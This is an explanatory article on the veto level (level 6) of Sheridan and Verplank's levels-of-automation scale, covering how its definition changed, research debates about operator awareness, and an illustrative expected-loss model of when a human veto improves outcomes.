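# Automation that acts unless a human vetoes it in time: level 6 of Sheridan's scale

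## The ten levels of automation and the place of the veto

At level 6 of Sheridan's scale of automation, a computer chooses an action and carries it out unless a human forbids it within a limited time. The scale has ten levels. At level 1 a human does the whole task unaided, and at level 10 a computer decides and acts without regard to anyone. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised the scale with William Verplank for *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people remotely operate submersible vehicles and the mechanical arms on them. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have since applied the scale to cockpits, air traffic control and robotics.

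At level 6, the veto level, the computer does not need the human's permission to act, but the human can still prevent the action. How useful the veto is depends on what the human is doing and what they know when the warning comes, and therefore on the kind of work for which Sheridan and Verplank made the scale.

### Supervisory control

By the 1970s human divers were near their depth limit, and going deeper put lives at risk. Remotely operated vehicles could go deeper, but their operators saw poorly in muddy water and their arms were clumsier than a diver's hands. Nobody knew how to build a robot that could do varied underwater jobs alone. The compromise, which engineers call supervisory control, was to give the vehicle a computer and let it act by itself for short periods under restricted conditions, while a remote operator watched it and could reprogram it or take over.

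In *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe a supervisor who only occasionally sends the computer commands and receives feedback, while the computer runs the process. They divide the supervisor's job into planning, teaching the computer the plan, monitoring, intervening, and learning from what happened. Olson and Wuennenberg, in *Autonomy Based Human-Vehicle Interface Standards for Remotely Operated Aircraft*, describe the same cycle for a drone operator. When told to change the aircraft's route, the operator decides whether to alter the heading or enter new waypoints, types in the instructions, and watches the displays to see whether the aircraft responds correctly. If it does not, the operator has to decide whether, when and how to step in. Operators tend to check the displays right after entering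 data, and Olson and Wuennenberg warn that a fault they miss then may be hard to spot later.

A veto is an unusual kind of intervention because it comes before the machine has done anything. It still depends on the human monitoring the machine first, and supervisory control saves effort by reducing monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a single air traffic controller can look after many aircraft because the pilots do the flying and the controller's own tasks do not need constant attention. Each process gets less attention as one person supervises more of them.

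*Flight to the Future* (1997), the National Research Council's study of air traffic control, gives reasons for keeping a person in the system to handle cases the designers missed. The reasons apply well beyond aviation: designers cannot foresee every situation, the software's models of decision-making are too simple, and automation is especially bad at detecting its own failures.

### The ten levels

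The same study reprints a version of the scale that Sheridan published in 1987. The table paraphrases that version and adds what happens at each level if the human does nothing.

| Level | Who does what | If the human does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The human does everything; the computer gives no help | No action |
| 2 | The computer lists all the options | No action |
| 3 | The computer cuts the list to a few | No action |
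| 4 | The computer recommends one option | No action |
| 5 (approval level) | The computer carries out its recommendation if the human says yes | No action |
| **6 (veto level)** | **The computer carries out its choice unless the human forbids it within a set time** | **The computer acts when the time runs out** |
| 7 (inform-after level) | The computer acts, then always tells the human | The computer acts |
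| 8 | The computer acts, and tells the human only if asked | The computer acts |
| 9 | The computer acts, and tells the human only if it decides to | The computer acts |
| 10 (full automation) | The computer decides and acts without regard to the human | The computer acts |

The last column changes only once, between levels 5 and 6. A system's default on silence is what it does when the human gives no answer, and from level 6 upwards that default is to act. The human can prevent the action at every level up to 6, but from level 7 upwards hears of it only afterwards or not at all. Level 6, the veto level, is therefore the only one at which the system acts if the human says nothing but a timely objection still stops it.

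No level is best for every task. The National Research Council suggests that most people would happily run an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, but would keep a baby-sitting robot at level 2 or below. Sheridan kept adjusting the scale, and in *Automation as alien* (2014) he published a nine-level version with the veto still at level 6. He added that people in aviation had argued for years over whether operators should stay "in the loop", as if it were a yes-or-no question, when the real dispute was over which level to use. Decision aids for air traffic controllers were then appearing at levels 2 to 5, just below the veto.

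### One case at three levels

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) illustrates the scale with a computer that warns an air traffic controller of a conflict between two aircraft and proposes a way to separate them. Suppose the computer proposes that one aircraft climb 2,000 feet.

At the approval level, the proposal appears on the controller's screen and stays there. If the controller accepts it, the computer sends the instruction to the aircraft. If the controller is busy with another emergency and never looks, the computer sends nothing and the two aircraft keep converging.

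The same computer could instead have a veto window, the time between its warning and its action. It would show its proposal with, say, thirty seconds on a clock. During that time, the controller can forbid the climb based on information the computer lacks, perhaps that the pilot has just reported severe turbulence above. If the controller says nothing, that in effect allows the climb.

At the inform-after level, the automation sends the instruction immediately and records it in a line on the screen. Under the National Research Council's strict reading of this level, the operator learns what the automation has done but cannot influence the decision. The controller in the example could still radio the pilot and order a descent, but that would be a new instruction, and the aircraft might already be climbing into the turbulence.

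The outcome in each case depends on whether the controller responds and whether the proposed climb is a good idea. In the next table, we assume that a controller who responds does so in time and judges the climb correctly.

| Situation | Approval level | Veto level | Inform-after level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller responds, climb is right | Aircraft climbs | Aircraft climbs | Aircraft climbs |
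| Controller responds, climb is wrong | No climb | No climb | Aircraft climbs; controller must correct it |
| Controller is silent, climb is right | No climb; conflict remains | Aircraft climbs | Aircraft climbs |
| Controller is silent, climb is wrong | No climb; conflict remains | Aircraft climbs | Aircraft climbs |

The veto level gives the same results as the approval level if the controller responds, and the same results as the inform-after level if the controller is silent, except that the aircraft then lose the seconds spent waiting for a veto. Level 6 alone therefore does not determine how much control the human has, because the same software can act independently when the controller is too overloaded to respond.

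The table also shows why the veto level can be useful. In this example, requiring approval leaves two aircraft on converging paths whenever the controller fails to respond. Letting the computer act unless vetoed may well be safer when doing nothing is dangerous and the computer is usually right. The case for requiring approval is stronger when the action is hard to undo and waiting does little harm.

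Airliners of the late 1980s and early 1990s used both kinds of default. The Airbus A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruising altitude until a pilot enabled it, so that function was at the approval level. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, the computers that managed the electrical, hydraulic and similar systems usually reconfigured them after a fault and then alerted the crew. The designers chose this inform-after level to spare the two-person crew some work.

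### Four functions, and which of them the scale describes

Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work that automation can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. In the example, radar and transponders acquire the positions of the two aircraft. Software projects their paths and finds that they will pass too close. The computer then selects the climb from the possible remedies and transmits the instruction.

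Each function can have its own level of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. The ten-level scale mainly describes the last two functions, deciding and acting, because options, recommendations, approval and veto all concern what to do and have little to do with how the computer detected a conflict. "Level 6" therefore applies chiefly to decision automation, the automation of the choice of action.

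This matters for the veto because a system at level 6 for decisions will often also be highly automated in gathering and analysing information. When a controller has thirty seconds to object, software has already detected the conflict and drawn the display. If the radar data are wrong, the warning, the proposal and the display the controller uses to check them may all be wrong.

Levels can also differ from task to task. Olson and Wuennenberg give the example of a drone that reports its position without human involvement but leaves collision avoidance to its operator, because the alarms for intruding aircraft are not reliable enough. Calling the whole drone "level 6" or "level 2" would be nearly meaningless.

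The National Research Council, following Nadine Sarter and David Woods, distinguishes a machine's autonomy from its authority. A machine has autonomy if it can carry out many operations with little operator input once started, and authority if it can do things the operator cannot override. The A320's computers have authority when they limit how steeply a pilot can bank or pitch the aircraft, because the crew can escape those limits only by switching off some of the flight control computers. The limits on the MD-11 and the Boeing 777 are softer, and a pilot can push past them. At the veto level, a machine has a good deal of autonomy from the outset but gains authority over the action, if at all, only when the time for a veto runs out.

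### Complacency and the loop

People who supervise automation face two problems. The first is complacency, the failure to check a machine closely because it has usually been right. It is more than laziness, because checking a reliable machine mostly confirms what the supervisor already believed, and other work is waiting. The second is out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity, the loss of awareness and skill that sets in after automation has been making the decisions. A supervisor with this problem may look hard and still not understand the situation.

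*Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2003 human factors standard, states that people cannot stay aware of a system's state passively. Without an active part in the work, they may understand less, respond more slowly in an emergency and, over the years, lose the knowledge they would need to take over. Users trust automation more when it performs reliably, but the FAA cautions that more trust is not always better, because users may then overlook errors. Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, told a 2018 National Academies workshop that adding automation, and making it more reliable, leaves its overseers less likely to be aware of critical information and less able to take over. If Endsley is right, the supervisor of a veto system that rarely errs will tend to be poorly prepared when it does.

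"Out of the loop" in this sense describes the person's condition, but the phrase can also describe a system's design. Smith, Mott and Williams (2024), in *Perspectives on Level of Autonomy Decisions in Space Robotics*, define a human *in* the loop as one whose command the robot needs before it acts, and a human *on* the loop as one who oversees a robot that acts independently and who can veto its actions. A human *out of* the loop by design has no veto. The approval level therefore puts the human in the loop, the veto level puts the human on the loop, and full automation leaves the human out of the loop. A controller with a working veto button is on the loop by design, but may be mentally out of the loop after a quiet hour.

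### Management by exception

Charles Billings, who studied cockpit automation at NASA, used different terms for similar levels. In management by consent, which corresponds to the approval level, automation waits for the human's agreement before it acts. In management by exception, it does everything the task requires unless the human objects. This is often the same as the veto level, but Billings's definition doesn't require the automation to warn the human before it acts or to allow a set time for objections.

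Olson and Wuennenberg describe a form of collision avoidance that this omission allows. Under their version of management by exception, the drone begins its evasive manoeuvre on its own, and the operator may intervene afterwards if it seems inappropriate. They suspect that this could demand more of the operator than giving consent does, because the operator has to recognise what the aircraft is doing, work out why, and have some means of stopping it, all during the manoeuvre. A scheme for drones by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, uses the phrase even more loosely. As EU Drone Port presents it, "manage by exception" means that the machine works independently and alerts the human only when an issue arises. The human need not watch in real time and, in ordinary operation, has no proposal to veto.

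Mitchell and colleagues tested management by exception as the highest of four levels of computer support. Each participant supervised four simulated military drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a limited time. Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets. Complacency could explain this, but so could overload, since an operator supervising four drones may notice a bad strike too late to stop it. Performance did not rise steadily with the amount of help. The worst results came from the level just below management by exception, where the computer predicted periods of overload and suggested remedies, and participants exhausted themselves trying to perfect all four drones' schedules at once.

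"On the loop" is used just as broadly. Air & Space Forces Magazine applies it to the pilotless wingmen planned by the US Air Force, whose human flight leads would monitor them and direct them "only as necessary". A flight lead may well see a turn only after the aircraft has begun it. The plan is stricter about weapons, since a human must verify and consent before they are used. The same person would therefore supervise firing at the approval level and flying under a much looser arrangement, and neither is a veto with a time limit.

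## How the definition changed between 1978 and 2000

In Sheridan and Verplank's original 1978 table, the human at level 6 had plenty of time to stop the computer. Within ten years, Sheridan had reworded the level to give the human only a restricted time. In 2000, he and two co-authors described machines at level 6 and above as having autonomy over decisions, and set conditions for building them.

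### The 1978 table

Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page report reviewed the jobs that remotely operated vehicles did under water, their sensors and arms, the programming languages for controlling the arms, and the research on how well people operated them. The scale of automation, a small part of the report, laid out a designer's options between manual control, which was tedious and prone to error, and a fully autonomous robot.

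The original scale was a three-page table, as Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) point out in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, though most people know it as a list of ten short sentences about the computer. The table described each level and had one column for the human's functions and another for the computer's. The functions were requesting options, getting them, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the human about it. Arrows between the columns showed how the functions depended on each other. For instance, the human's request for options led the computer to find them.

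The table's title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as whether to close a gripper on an object. Recovering an object from the seabed takes many such steps, and a designer could put each at a different level. The title did not define level 6 for the whole recovery.

The 1978 wording given here comes from a figure in which Johnson and colleagues redrew the entry for level 6, not from the report itself. In the figure, the computer selects an action and "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". The only change they mention making is the addition of a duty, taken from level 8, to report afterwards if the human asks.

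Promising plenty of time was probably realistic in undersea work. At MIT in those years, T. L. Brooks was writing a thesis on a system for controlling a mechanical arm. In one sample program, the arm removed a nut from a bolt by gripping it, giving it half a turn and pulling. If the nut resisted, the arm turned it again. The operator could stop the arm with a button or take over by pulling on the control stick. This was not a veto, because the operator had chosen the program, but it gives an idea of the pace. An operator who saw the arm working on the wrong nut would often have had several half-turns in which to stop it.

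### From plenty of time to a restricted time

The scale included a time limit on the veto by 1987, when Sheridan published a version that the National Research Council reprinted. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens kept the limit in 2000. At their level 6, the computer "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution".

Suppose that a submersible's computer decides to cut a tangled line, and the operator needs forty seconds in muddy water to make out whether the line is rubbish or the vehicle's own tether. A one-minute warning would satisfy both definitions. A system that gave only ten seconds would still be at level 6 by the later wording, but not by the 1978 wording, because the operator could not identify the line in time to stop the cut.

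The change shifted responsibility for timing from the designer to the operator. To meet the 1978 definition, a designer had to find out how long a person needs to understand the proposed action and stop it, and then make the computer give its warning at least that early. Under the later definition, the designer can choose any length of time, and the operator has to object before it runs out. This reduces the operator's role, because the time allowed may be too short to understand the action and stop it.

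An advantage of the later wording is that it covers urgent decisions. A controller does not have plenty of time when two aircraft are converging, so a scale that required it would have excluded a computer that gives the controller thirty seconds to object. "Restricted" also does not have to mean "too short", since a ten-minute window is restricted too. But the label now covers both ten-minute and ten-second windows, so a level 6 rating no longer guarantees that a person can stop the system.

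Some later writers divided the level further, with a "level 6.5" and, at NASA, two separate veto levels, while others loosened it. Miller (2005), in *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation*, replaced the ten levels with seven kinds of authority a supervisor might give a subordinate, human or machine. The nearest to the veto level is "override", under which the subordinate proceeds until the supervisor steps in. The two might agree on a waiting period, but Miller does not require one. He adds that the supervisor may be unable to step in soon enough, or may make the system unstable by doing so, and he leaves the supervisor to manage both problems.

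| Version | What the human has before the action | Would a ten-second warning qualify if the operator needs forty? |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Notice in plenty of time to stop it | No |
| Sheridan, 1987, and Parasuraman and colleagues, 2000 | A restricted time to veto it | Yes |
| Miller, 2005 ("override") | A right to step in, perhaps with a waiting period | Yes, and so might no waiting period at all |

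### When the 2000 paper accepts level 6

Sheridan and Verplank had described a designer's options, and Parasuraman and colleagues wanted to help the designer choose among them. For each of their four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting), the designer picks a provisional level of automation. The designer then asks whether that level would change the workload of the people who work with the automation, and whether they would still know what was going on, check the machine's work and keep their skills. Finally, the designer considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be, and revises the level if necessary.

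The consequences of errors matter most for decision automation. Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the severity of an error multiplied by its probability. A computer that makes one error in a thousand decisions may be a good choice for dimming the lights in a control room but a bad one for keeping aircraft apart.

They accept decision automation at level 6 or above in three circumstances. The first is when the risk is low, because it then does little harm if a supervisor loses track of what the machine is doing, and asking for a human decision every time would take attention from more important work. The second is when events move too fast for a person, so the machine may have to act alone even if the risk is high. Examples are a nuclear reactor that drops its control rods by itself when it detects a serious fault, and automatic ground collision avoidance in combat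 aircraft. The third is when a decision is risky but nobody will ever expect a human to take over.

Where the risk is high and a human may have to take over, Parasuraman and colleagues require the designer to show that operators will stay aware of the situation, keep checking the automation and retain the skill to do the job themselves. They set this condition because of out-of-the-loop unfamiliarity.

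These rules treat levels 6 to 10 alike, and they fit the veto level rather badly. If events move too fast for a person to respond, a veto window is useless, and the designer might as well choose level 7 or higher. There is also little reason to offer a veto if nobody expects the human to intervene. A veto can work for low-risk decisions, but there it has little to prevent. People most want a veto over risky decisions, where the burden of proof applies.

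Forbidding one action is arguably easier than taking over the whole job. A controller who vetoes a climb does not have to fly the aircraft, and may need to know only that there is turbulence above. This answers the worry about skill better than the worry about awareness, because the controller still has to know enough to recognise that the climb is wrong. After the veto, the two aircraft are still converging, and the controller must find another way to separate them.

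### Air traffic control and the error-trapping step

For future air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend a high level of automation in gathering and analysing information, as long as the automation is reliable. They would also allow highly automated decisions where the risk is low. For high-risk decisions, such as how to separate two aircraft on converging paths, they recommend a low level. For the 2,000-foot climb, the computer could detect the conflict, display the projected paths and perhaps suggest remedies, but the controller would decide what to do.

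They also want a person to carry out the computer's choice if designers automate more of the decision than this. The computer would select the climb, and the controller would have to send the instruction to the pilot. They call this an error-trapping step because the controller gets a last chance to notice a mistake while sending it.

With error-trapping, the aircraft climbs only if the controller acts, whereas at the veto level it climbs unless the controller objects in time. This in effect returns the system to the approval level, even though the computer has made all the choices. It also brings back that level's weakness, because the aircraft will not climb if the controller is too busy elsewhere to respond.

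It is less certain how many errors the step would trap. Sending an instruction takes a few seconds in which the controller has to attend to its content, which is more attention than a silent controller gives it. But a controller who has sent several hundred correct instructions in a row may become complacent and send the next one out of habit without judging it, just as a complacent controller can let a veto window pass.

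### What the short list left out

By 2000, Sheridan wrote, people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues quote this remark to support their argument that people who use the short list have forgotten much of the original, and they take level 6 as their example.

According to Johnson and colleagues, "autonomy" can mean that a machine needs no help or that nobody directs it. A level 6 machine is fully autonomous in the first sense, because it finds the options, selects one and starts the action. They say it has no autonomy in the second sense, because it works on the human's initiative and under the human's control. One could also call it semi-autonomous because it is at level 6 of 10, but the number does not determine which description is right.

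Johnson and colleagues' claim that the machine has no freedom from direction is hard to reconcile with Parasuraman and colleagues, who see autonomy over decisions from level 6 upwards. The two groups use different versions of the level. In Johnson and colleagues' figure, the human requests the options, asks the computer to select one, and has an "approve action" function before the action starts, which comes close to the approval level. In the 2000 version, the computer needs no approval and acts if the human is silent, so it is reasonable to call it undirected at that moment.

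Johnson and colleagues find that the same figure also lacks a "stop" function, although telling the human in time to stop an action implies that the human can stop it. They suggest that the function is missing because the table arranges the work as a sequence in which the human and the computer take turns. But a person with a veto has to follow and assess the computer's actions as they happen.

They would rather list what each party needs from the other. A human who has to approve an action needs to know the computer's reasoning and how confident it is. The computer needs the human's approval and any limits on what it may do. For a veto, such a list would be more useful to a designer than the number 6, because it shows what has to be on the screen during the veto window. It would not show whether a veto is the right arrangement.

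Johnson and colleagues also object that researchers have stretched a scale for one elementary step to cover whole activities. Miller points out that Sheridan's levels specify how much authority a machine has but little about the task it has authority over. In his example, a supervisor can delegate a drone's entire mission to fly over a target and photograph it, only the flight to the target, or a single waypoint. Level 6 would cover both a veto over one waypoint, where the supervisor judges one turn, and a veto over the mission, where the supervisor judges the choice of aircraft, the route and the photography together, perhaps in the same number of seconds.

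Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to a single scale from human control to automation because it will lead designers to suppose that more of one must mean less of the other. He puts them on separate axes and argues that many good systems score high on both. Surgical robots, for example, are highly automated and let a surgeon make more precise incisions. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated with little human control, which is appropriate because there is no time for a human to intervene. He classes the flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX as excessive automation. It relied on one sensor, its designers left it out of the manual, and pilots were not trained to override it.

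Separate axes for automation and human control, as in Shneiderman's diagram, describe the veto level better than a single scale. Suppose two computers choose and carry out the same action equally well, but one operator has two seconds to object and the other has two minutes. Both systems are at level 6 and equally automated, but the second operator has far more control. The diagram would show this difference, but Shneiderman offers no way to calculate how much control a person has.

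Sheridan and Verplank proposed the intermediate levels because full autonomy was out of reach, and they expected more capable computers to increase the need for good interaction between people and machines. Shneiderman is less fair to them when he writes that computer autonomy was central to their ten levels and that the underlying message is that full automation is the goal. His complaint applies better to people who later read the scale as a series of steps toward full automation. He quotes a 2012 report in which the US Defense Science Board similarly called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as the scientific basis for a development plan.

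Sheridan agreed with some of this. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that he said in 2018 that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He cited the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context. His disclaimer fits the 1978 table, which set out possibilities, but it is harder to reconcile with the 2000 paper, which he co-wrote and which offered designers a basis for deciding what to automate and how far. On the most charitable reading, the ten levels only name the options, and the advice comes from the questions about people, reliability and risk.

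### Whether the levels predict how people perform

That advice depends on the prediction that people lose awareness as the level of automation rises, which would give designers reason to be wary of level 6 in risky work. If the prediction is wrong, Parasuraman and colleagues impose a heavier burden of proof than necessary.

The argument peaked in a special issue of a human factors journal. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports that David Kaber of North Carolina State University opened the issue by summarizing criticisms of the levels, including that they do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Kaber still wanted to keep and refine the levels because he found them handy and thought designers had nothing better.

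Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, answered that a handy model is of little use if its predictions are poor. They re-examined a 2014 analysis in which Linda Onnasch and colleagues had combined 18 studies. Only four of the studies used participants who were not students, and one of those four gave military personnel tasks outside their expertise. The results from the four were weak and inconsistent. A study of air traffic controllers found no relation between the degree of automation and any of six measures, including performance, workload and awareness. Automation was associated with better routine performance among airline pilots but worse routine performance among the military personnel.

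Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the levels may predict how people do on simple tasks, but doubt that the predictions carry over to complex work. They report similar doubts in two industries. Several airlines at first defined strict levels of cockpit automation for their pilots, but gave this up because pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in many combinations, which do not fit on a single scale. At a petroleum engineers' workshop in 2014, a software architect from the drilling company Schlumberger asked whether anyone had found the levels useful. Nobody said yes, although a technical group had been reviewing them for five or six meetings.

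These episodes are stronger evidence against using one number for a whole cockpit or drilling rig than against using level 6 for a single decision, which is how Sheridan and Verplank had framed it. An airline that stops ranking automation by level can still ask whether a particular function acts if the pilot does not respond.

Christopher Wickens, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, defended the approach in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argued that designers could meet some of Kaber's concerns by simplifying the model in places and elaborating it in others. His main argument rests on a trade-off that he and his colleagues call the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. More automation improves people's performance and reduces their workload while it is working. When it fails, they do worse than they would have with less automation, because they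 have lost track of the situation. The 18 studies taken together show this pattern.

Jamieson and Skraaning ran a study in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). Licensed operators tested the plant's pressure relief system using computerised procedures, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. More automation did not make them worse at dealing with a failure, and their measured awareness of the situation improved.

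Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that this was the wrong kind of failure. A valve in the plant had failed to close, but the computerised procedures had kept working. Automation that helps people handle faults could well make them better at it, as long as the automation itself doesn't fail. The trade-off concerns what happens when the automation is wrong or stops. This is their strongest objection, and it applies directly to the veto, which a supervisor needs when the computer has chosen badly.

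They had other complaints. The awareness measure recorded whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew if a valve was open or closed at that moment. The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not compare good conditions with bad. With eight crews in each condition, it may have been too small to detect a difference. The operators' ratings of their own experience did suggest that they felt further out of the loop with more automation.

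In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their sceptical conclusion. Wickens and colleagues concede that their 18 studies included too few professionals doing realistic work, and they regard the question as open. An open question does not justify putting a risky decision at level 6. Under the rule of 2000, the designer has to supply the evidence by testing the particular system on the people who will use it, with some of the computer's choices wrong.

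## The conditions under which a veto changes the outcome

A designer can test a veto system on cases where some of the computer's choices are wrong and count how many of those wrong choices the operators stop. That count is not enough to decide whether the veto is worth having, because operators also block some good actions, and every action has to wait for the veto window to close. The small model below puts these effects on one scale. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a published result.

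### Four steps to an effective veto

Suppose again that a computer proposes a 2,000-foot climb to an air traffic controller, and that the climb is wrong because of severe turbulence above. To stop it, the controller has to notice the warning, judge the climb wrong, and respond before the veto window closes. The veto then has to keep the instruction from going out.

Call the probabilities of these four steps n, j, t and s. Each is conditional on the steps before it. For instance, t is the chance that a controller who has noticed the warning and judged the climb wrong also responds in time. The chance of an effective veto, q, is then

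q = n × j × t × s

If n is 0.9, j is 0.6, t is 0.8 and s is 0.95, then q is about 0.41. Most wrong actions still go ahead, even though three of the four steps succeed at least 80 per cent of the time.

Because the four probabilities multiply, q cannot be higher than the lowest of them. A perfect stop mechanism would raise q only from 0.41 to 0.43, while perfect judgement would raise it to 0.68. Improving one step can also make another worse. A fuller explanation on the screen may help the controller judge the climb, but it takes time to read, so j may rise while t falls. A longer window raises t, because more responses arrive before it closes, but it delays every action.

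### What a veto saves and what it costs

Let p be the chance that the computer's action is wrong, and C the loss from a wrong action. If the computer acts at once, the expected loss per action is pC. This applies to both full automation and the inform-after level, but at the inform-after level a human may repair some of the damage after hearing of the action, so C is the loss that remains.

At the veto level, wrong actions that get through cost p(1 − q)C. There are also wrongful vetoes. If f is the chance that the human vetoes a right action, and B is the cost of losing that action, they add (1 − p)fB. Waiting adds W to every action, whether or not anyone objects. If an effective veto costs nothing, the total is

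p(1 − q)C + (1 − p)fB + W

The veto level is therefore better than acting at once only if

pqC > (1 − p)fB + W

The left side is the harm that effective vetoes prevent, and the right side is the price of having the veto.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the computer's actions are wrong and that the human vetoes 1 per cent of the right ones. The loss is 100 units for each wrong action, 20 for each right action vetoed, and 0.2 for waiting. The table compares this system with one whose much shorter window cuts t to 0.2 and the loss from waiting to 0.1.

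| Expected loss per action | Acting at once | Veto level, longer window | Veto level, shorter window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of stopping a wrong action (q) | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Loss from wrong actions | 2.00 | 1.18 | 1.79 |
| Loss from wrongful vetoes | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Loss from waiting | 0 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **2.00** | **1.58** | **2.09** |

The longer window reduces the loss by about a fifth. With the shorter window, the system does worse than with no veto, although the operator notices and judges exactly as well as before.

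The second result depends on f staying at 0.01. A shorter window also prevents some wrongful vetoes. If it cut wrongful vetoes to a quarter, as it does effective ones, the loss would be 1.94, slightly less than the loss from acting at once. But people in a hurry may object to actions they would have accepted on reflection. A designer therefore has to measure both kinds of veto at the window length the system will use.

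With the longer window, the operator stops about 8 of the 20 wrong actions in every 1,000 and blocks about 10 of the 980 right ones. More than half of the vetoes are mistakes, but the veto is still worth having because a wrong action does five times as much harm as blocking a right one. An organisation that graded its operators on how often their vetoes were justified could discourage them from making useful vetoes.

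The case for a veto weakens as the computer makes fewer errors. If everything else stays the same, allowing time for a veto and acting at once work equally well when just under 1 per cent of actions are wrong. Below that rate, the operator can stop too few errors to make up for the delays and the vetoes of correct actions.

The same numbers can be applied to the approval level. Suppose that there is no clock, but the operator overlooks one proposal in ten, which then never goes ahead. The operator judges the others as before, and waiting still adds a loss of 0.2. If missing a right action adds a loss of 20, the approval level is the worst of the three, with a loss of 3.08, mostly from overlooked proposals. If missing a right action adds only 2, approval is the best at 1.14, against 1.40 at the veto level and 2.00 for acting at once. Whether the system should act when the operator is silent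 therefore depends heavily on the loss from missing a right action.

### Supervisors who never object and supervisors who always do

If the supervisor never vetoes, q and f are both zero and the loss is pC + W, or 2.20 with the longer window. The computer takes the same actions as under full automation, but later. If the supervisor vetoes every action by reflex, always in time, and the stop always works, q and f are both 1. No action goes ahead, and the loss is (1 − p)B + W, or 19.80. Blocking everything would lead to a smaller loss than acting at once only if more than about 17 per cent of the actions were wrong, and a computer that unreliable should probably not be choosing actions.

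Between these limits, a supervisor has to tell wrong actions from right ones. In the example, even if waiting did no harm, the supervisor would have to be about ten times as likely to veto a wrong action as a right one. For a single decision, blocking the action is worthwhile only if the chance that it is wrong is more than one in six, because the expected harm of letting it through then exceeds that of blocking it. Before looking at the case, the supervisor should put that chance at one in fifty. Raising it to one in six takes fairly strong evidence, more than a vague unease.

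Never objecting can therefore be the right policy. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) describes a control room operator who receives an alert that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. Cleaning a container that still holds milk costs 5,040 shekels, and going to inspect an empty one costs 750. If the operator also thinks the container is empty, the chance that it still holds milk is 0.00003, and the expected loss from cleaning it is well under one shekel. The alert is so much more accurate than the operator that the best policy is to start cleaning even when the operator suspects a false alert. The operator in this case approves the cleaning rather than vetoing it, but a veto would make just as little difference. The study calculates that the operator's causal responsibility is zero, even though the operator answers for any losses.

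The measure behind that figure comes from Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*. They use entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, and ask how uncertain the outcome remains once one knows everything the automation has sensed, inferred and chosen. They divide this by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

Responsibility = H(outcome, given the automation) ÷ H(outcome)

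H is entropy. The result is 0 if the automation alone determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

Douer and Meyer apply the measure to a weapon that classifies objects as targets, with the operator either in the loop (authorising each attack) or on the loop (able to abort it). In their model, the two roles differ only in whether the operator has to act or can stay passive. They can use one formula for both because they leave out time and assume that the operator makes a decision in every case. In the terms used above, n and t are both 1, and silence is always a deliberate refusal in the loop or deliberate consent on the loop. The approval and veto levels produce different outcomes when silence can also mean that the operator was busy or late.

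Douer and Meyer's responsibility score measures how much the human influences the outcome, not how much the human improves it. If the computer proposes an action in half of all cases and the operator in the longer-window example can veto it, that operator scores about 0.07. An operator who decided every veto by tossing a coin would score 0.62. Douer and Meyer rule out this second operator by assuming that operators are rational, but a regulator who used the score to check for meaningful human control would also need to know how often the vetoes were right.

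### When a machine should act on its own judgement

Weighing errors by the harm they do is a well-established way to choose between people and machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, used expected values to decide whether a human or automation should detect failures. Their method requires the rates at which each misses real failures and raises false alarms, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit from right ones, and how common failures are.

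Suppose 1 per cent of checks involve a failure. A machine misses 1 per cent of failures and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of normal checks. A human misses 20 per cent of failures but raises a false alarm in only 1 per cent of normal checks. If the loss is 1,000 for a missed failure and 10 for a false alarm, the expected loss per check is 0.60 for the machine and 2.10 for the human. If the loss for a missed failure is only 100, the expected loss is 0.51 for the machine and 0.30 for the human, so the human is the better choice.

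Sheridan and Parasuraman note that the method can also compare modes of automation, and the veto model does this. It divides the human's success rate into four steps and adds a penalty for waiting. A veto also changes which error rates matter, because the supervisor sees only cases in which the computer has already decided to act, and these may be harder to judge than cases in general. An operator's record of detecting failures unaided is therefore a poor guide to how well they will veto.

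Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, asked when a machine should take control without waiting for a human. In their first case, the car ahead brakes hard and the driver behind does nothing. The computer can either warn the driver or apply the brakes itself. A warning prevents the accident only if the computer recognises both the danger and that the driver is not braking, and the driver then responds. Automatic braking does not require the driver to respond. If the computer recognises the danger with probability 0.95 and the driver's failure to brake with probability 0.99, and 70 per cent of drivers respond to a warning, the warning prevents about 66 per cent of the accidents and automatic braking about 94 per cent.

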